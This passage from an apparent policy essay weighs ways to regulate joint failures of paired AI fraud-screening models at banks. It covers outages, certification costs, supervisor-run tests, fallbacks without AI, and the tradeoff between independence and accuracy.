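| Require published joint failure rates | No effect | Helps if everyone uses the same test | Helps criminals if firms name their models | Mostly the cost of labels; easy to flatter |
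| Require a certificate for named high-stakes uses | No effect | Good for the kinds of error tested | Helps only if the auditor also tests attacks | Expensive; feasible for a few uses |
| Have supervisors test the models a whole sector uses | No effect | Good for comparing pairs and for errors shared between firms | One team can look for weaknesses on everyone's behalf | Cheap per firm, but needs scarce experts |
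| Require a fallback that uses no AI model | Best protection | Helps only if it also checks what the models cleared | Different weaknesses, but criminals can learn fixed rules | Feasible now; causes delays and needs staff |

The two-provider rule mainly protects against outages, and not against all of them. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages at about the same time, which *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) called unusual. *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (Xinhua, 2026) reports an infrastructure problem at Anthropic, a routing error at OpenAI and an outage at the Memphis computing centre of SpaceXAI, which makes Grok. SpaceXAI apologised to "compute partners" affected by the Memphis outage, but no public information confirms a common cause. A bank that used Claude and Grok could have lost both for part of the morning, but it would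 still have been better off than a bank with only Grok, some of whose services were down for three and a half hours.

The rule does much less about shared errors. When Gorbett and colleagues paired models from different families, the joint failure rate barely moved.

Publishing joint failure rates would at least draw attention to the right number. But a bank that chose its own test could get a low rate by using easy frauds, much as the factories in Gujarat got good readings from auditors they hired themselves. If every bank used the same secret test, the rates would be comparable, but many banks would probably buy the pair with the lowest rate and so share its weaknesses.

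A supervisor can also look for similar behavior without examining any models. *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (2026), a study of investment funds that use AI, proposes using the holdings that US funds disclose each quarter to calculate how often two funds change a holding in the same direction, then subtracting one half so that funds trading at random score zero. This costs little, but the score doesn't distinguish shared mistakes from justified agreement. Two funds that sell a failing company's shares score as highly as two that make the same mistake.

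Testing by supervisors would go further. Cecchetti and colleagues argue that European authorities should pool this kind of work, because a few providers supply everyone and authorities on tight budgets compete with banks and technology firms for experts. They think pooling would matter most if authorities had to test models before firms could use them. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) recommends that US agencies monitor how many employers depend on the same hiring algorithms, and warns that models from different companies can reject the same people.

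British MPs want the Bank of England and the FCA to run AI-specific stress tests, according to Digital Watch's *UK watchdogs warned over AI risks in financial services*. These tests would show how well the financial system copes with a market shock caused by AI. That would be useful, but it wouldn't show how often two models go wrong together. The Bank of England says in its *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* that the risks are likely to increase, potentially rapidly, as firms plan to use more advanced AI.

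A fallback without AI is the only one of the five that works when every provider is down. The bank clears about 11,400 payments an hour, so reviewing them all by hand at two minutes each would take 380 investigators on duty. Fixed rules would therefore have to handle most payments, for example by letting small payments to familiar recipients through and delaying the rest.

The fallback also has to run all the time if it is to catch shared errors. When A and B both miss a fraud, nothing alerts the bank, so a fallback triggered by an alarm would never start. In the earlier example, both models missed 1.1% of hijacked-account frauds, at a cost of about €350,000 a year. If the bank phoned customers before sending any large payment to a new recipient, and this stopped half of those frauds, it would save about €176,000 a year without anyone having to certify anything. However, a criminal who learned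 the bank's limit would presumably stay just under it. Stock exchanges' circuit breakers, a similarly simple safeguard, also have a predictable threshold, and Cecchetti and colleagues cite research showing that prices swing much more as they approach it.

None of these policies does much to stop a criminal who can keep trying. If A and B jointly miss 0.2% of altered payments and each attempt is a fresh chance, someone who makes 500 attempts has a 63% chance of getting one through. Even if the models failed independently, the chance would be 26%. If the bank froze an account after three held payments, the chance at the higher rate would fall to 0.6% per account, which is a much bigger improvement than independence offers. (Criminals who can buy access to both models can still practise elsewhere.)

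### What it would cost

Asking models questions is cheap. The queries for the experiments in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* cost about $270, including about $111 for the largest runs, such as those with 67 models. With abandoned and exploratory runs, the total was about $560. But most of the questions came from public benchmarks with answer keys, and programs did most of the marking, whereas the bank has to establish for itself which payments were frauds.

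A alone would let through about €1 million of fraud a year, and adding B would cut that to about €390,000, saving about €610,000. With 100 million payments to screen each year, B is worth having only if it costs less than about 0.6 cents per payment. At that price, even if A costs as much as B, running both models on the 9,150 frauds and 20,000 genuine payments in the certificate's test would cost about €350.

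The other costs are far higher. The following estimates assume that an investigator needs 15 minutes to check a fraud and costs €60 an hour, and that the audit takes 50 days at €1,000 a day:

| Item | Cost per test |
|---|---|
| Queries to both models | €350 |
| One check of each of the 9,150 fraud labels | €137,000 |
| A second check of a random fifth | €27,000 |
| Drawing the sample, verifying the set-up, writing the report | €50,000 |
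| Total | About €215,000 |

The table leaves out the cost of maintaining a secret test set and of getting access to the providers' training records. Access is hard to price because a provider can refuse to grant it.

A certificate that lasts six months would cost the bank about €430,000 a year. At a correlation of 0.3, the bank loses €390,000 a year to joint failures, and reducing those failures to its limit would save €290,000. The certificate would therefore cost more than it could save, and it would save money only if the bank responded by changing its models or adding checks.

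Certification would be worth it if ten banks used the same pair of models in the same way and split the cost of labelling, since each would pay about €134,000 a year. A bank with five times as many frauds would gain too, because the size of the test depends on the limit and not on the size of the bank.

The case for requiring certification is stronger if customers bear the losses, because the bank then has little reason to spend money on preventing them. If the bank refunds its customers, it bears the losses itself and can decide for itself whether a certificate is worth buying.

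Certifying every combination on the market separately would be far too expensive. Ten models with three supported versions each make 405 pairs of versions from different models. If each of the ten developers released a new version every two months, there would be 60 new versions a year and about 1,620 new pairs. Certifying those new pairs at €215,000 each would cost about €350 million a year.

A supervisor with one labelled test set could compare the same pairs for a tiny fraction of that. Each version needs to run on the set only once, because the supervisor can count any pair's joint failures from the two models' records. At 0.6 cents a query, running 60 new versions on 29,150 cases would cost about €10,500, plus the labels, which all the pairs share.

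These cheap comparisons have two drawbacks. The supervisor would probably use one standard prompt, while the bank uses its own, so its results may differ. And with so many pairs, some would look good by luck. If all 405 were exactly at the limit, about 20 would pass a test with 95% confidence. A bank could use the results to choose a pair, but should then test that pair on its own fraud cases.

### Paying too much for independence

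A rule that rewards low correlation could lead the bank to buy a worse safeguard. Suppose it considers replacing B with F or G, two models whose failures are much less correlated with A's but which miss more frauds:

| Partner for A | Misses alone | Correlation with A | Both miss | Yearly loss from joint misses | Loss per week if A is down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 3% | 0.3 | 0.78% | €390,000 | €29,000 |
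| F | 6% | 0.1 | 0.45% | €230,000 | €58,000 |
| G | 15% | 0.1 | 0.80% | €400,000 | €144,000 |

Replacing B with F as A's partner is worthwhile. F misses twice as many frauds as B overall, but it catches 77% of the ones that A misses, compared with 61% for B. G has the same low correlation with A as F does, but it is a slightly worse partner than B. At a correlation of 0.1, a partner is no better than B once it misses more than about 14% of frauds. Even a fully independent model would be no better than B if it missed 39% of frauds.

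The last column shows another cost of independence. If A is down, the bank depends on its partner alone, and F lets through twice as much fraud as B. F would still be the better choice overall unless A were down for more than about five weeks a year. A regulator who cared mainly about outages might prefer B, and one who cared mainly about shared errors would prefer F. (The table ignores false alarms, which could also differ.)

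Experiments on voting show the same tradeoff. In the 455 trios that *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* tested, a majority vote on hard questions was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the best member, because two weaker models could outvote a strong one. Diversity did help among models of similar accuracy. Three different models beat three answers from the single best model by 2.7 points on average, with a gain in all 60 data splits tested. The bank doesn't take a majority vote, so its figures would differ, but it too should compare partners of similar quality before paying for diversity.

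### Objections to a mandate

A certificate could make people careless. Suppose the bank's investigators catch half of the frauds that A and B both miss. With a joint failure rate of 0.3%, the bank loses €75,000 a year. It then finds a better pair, gets a certificate for 0.2% and dismisses the investigators. Its losses rise to €100,000, even though the certificate is accurate. Investors did something similar on a much larger scale when they relied on triple-A mortgage ratings instead of examining the loans.

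Cecchetti and colleagues write that people who see an AI system do well at one task tend to trust it at others, and that they are quick to abandon an algorithm once it makes a mistake. If many banks had certificates for the same pair and it failed publicly, they might all drop it in the same week and have nothing to replace it with. Certifying only a narrow claim, with an expiry date, reduces the risk of excessive trust. Regulators can reduce both that risk and the risk of sudden abandonment by keeping all other requirements for firms that hold a certificate, at least until they have seen how certified pairs perform.

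A mandate would burden small firms more than large ones. A bank with a tenth of the example bank's frauds would still need 4,575 hijacked-account cases, which would take more than four years to collect. Getting down to the limit would save it only €29,000 a year. Small AI developers could suffer too, because every new model needs testing with every likely partner, and banks may not bother to do it. The trade association techUK already wants British financial firms to make their supplier checks more consistent. According to Business Quarter's *Financial firms face growing AI dependencies* (2026), cutting duplicated checks could help smaller developers sell to these firms.

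This is a good argument against making each bank buy its own certificate, but a weaker one against having a supervisor run the tests. A small developer could add its model to a shared test for a few hundred euros. If its model's failures overlapped little with those of the big models, the results would help it attract customers.

Firms might also respond by making their models different in ways that don't matter. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies what can be achieved when all the models must learn from the same dataset. It separates two causes of error, one of which is random choices during training, such as the starting values. For certain stable learning methods, it proves that retraining with new random choices helps, because the chance that every copy fails on a given case shrinks exponentially with the number of copies.

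Other errors come from gaps in the data, and retraining can't fill those. Suppose a kind of fraud makes up a share p of all payments, and the shared dataset contains N payments chosen at random. The chance that it contains no example is

(1 − p)ᴺ ≈ e^(−pN)

With p at one in 10,000 and N at 10,000, that chance is 37%, and every model trained on the set may then miss this kind of fraud. Reducing the chance to 1% takes 4.6 times as much data. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the worst case, the amount of data must grow with the logarithm of 1/γ, where γ is the acceptable chance that all the models fail on a given case. Their proofs cover simple yes/no classifiers, not large language models, but A and B could easily miss the same cases if both companies collected much the same public text.

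A two-provider rule would give such models full credit. A limit on the joint failure rate would give them credit only if their differences reduced joint failures, so this objection is mostly a reason to measure joint failures. But it does apply to any scheme that awards points for different architectures or training methods.

There may be too few good models for the rule to work. Four capable providers make only six pairs, and if just one pair met the limit, every bank would have to buy from the same two providers. The mandate would then create the concentration that regulators worry about. Banks may also have fewer models to choose from than suppliers, because, as Business Quarter points out, different suppliers may build on the same underlying model.

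The second check needn't be one of the best models. F misses twice as many frauds as B but is still better at catching A's errors. The bank could also use hand-written rules, or an older kind of fraud model trained only on the bank's own records. But before making a limit compulsory, a regulator should find out whether enough acceptable pairs exist, which a sector-wide test would show.

### Why not just measure the whole system?

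The bank ultimately cares how much fraud gets through, so it can measure that and largely ignore how the two models' failures are related. The joint failure rate is the failure rate of the whole screen, so a certificate that sets an upper limit on that rate already covers the system, and a separate finding of independence adds nothing.

A certificate of independence would be useful when the system fails too rarely for an auditor to measure its failure rate directly. But showing independence in that case would take as much testing as measuring the failure rate, so the certificate would be unobtainable. When failures are common, the auditor can measure the rate directly and doesn't need the certificate.

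Measuring the whole system also works better when the system includes more than the two models. The models' joint failure rate overstates the bank's losses if investigators review some of the payments that A and B clear, and understates them if the bank's software sometimes sends payments without waiting for B. An end-to-end test would account for both effects.

The bank should still record each model's misses separately, so that it knows how the screen would perform if A were switched off. This takes almost no extra work, since the test has to run both models anyway.

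Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, question whether diversity between algorithms is worth protecting. They mostly discuss hiring, and argue that if all employers used one algorithm, discrimination might be easier to detect and correct, because the results would depend directly on a single ranking. They accept that several algorithms can hold more information than one, but say that someone could combine them into a single larger algorithm that did at least as well, though they are unsure whether this is practical. They see arguments both for and against the worry that a shared algorithm is too easy to game.

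Their point about correction applies to the bank, which could fix one well-understood system more easily than two obscure ones. Their argument that diversity changes who loses out, but not how many, doesn't apply to the bank. With 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people go without a job whichever algorithms the employers use, but the number of frauds that A and B both miss isn't fixed, and a better choice of models can reduce it.

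### Where certification could start

Certification looks feasible now for decisions that firms make in large numbers, where the right answer becomes known within months and a joint failure rate of roughly 0.1% or more is tolerable. The two models should also answer separately and keep the same set-up for long enough to test. Payment screening meets these conditions, and invoice checks and routine sorting of insurance claims probably do too.

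Medical screening is a harder case because most of the people screened are healthy. If six women in a thousand have breast cancer, a test with 4,575 cancers needs the records of about 760,000 women. With a limit of 2% instead of 0.2%, it would need about 76,000, which a national screening programme could manage but a single hospital probably couldn't. The hospital would also have to wait for cancers missed at the scan to be discovered.

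For rare catastrophes, such as two models both approving an action that shuts down a power grid, certification would require too many cases to be feasible. A regulator should instead assume that both models can fail together and require a safeguard that still works when they do, such as a physical limit on what the system can switch off. For banks, Cecchetti and colleagues suggest that supervisors could demand extra capital from any bank whose use or oversight of AI they consider imprudent. Supervisors wouldn't need to know the joint failure rate to do this, but they would have to rely on judgement.

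Open-ended agents, which choose their own steps towards a goal, are poorly suited to certification even when their mistakes are common. An auditor can't draw a fair sample of cases if each action changes what the agent encounters next, and may struggle to say what counts as a failure. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* found that the joint failure rate depended heavily on how judges marked the answers, even in the much simpler task of answering science questions in free form.

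Agents also react to one another. A sale by one can set off sales by others, so testing two agents separately would miss part of the danger. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the Bank of England has warned that increasingly autonomous systems could make markets more volatile, and has examined what might happen when many agents respond to similar information. A firm can still certify a narrow step in an agent's work, such as the check on each payment it proposes, if that step produces enough cases with known answers.
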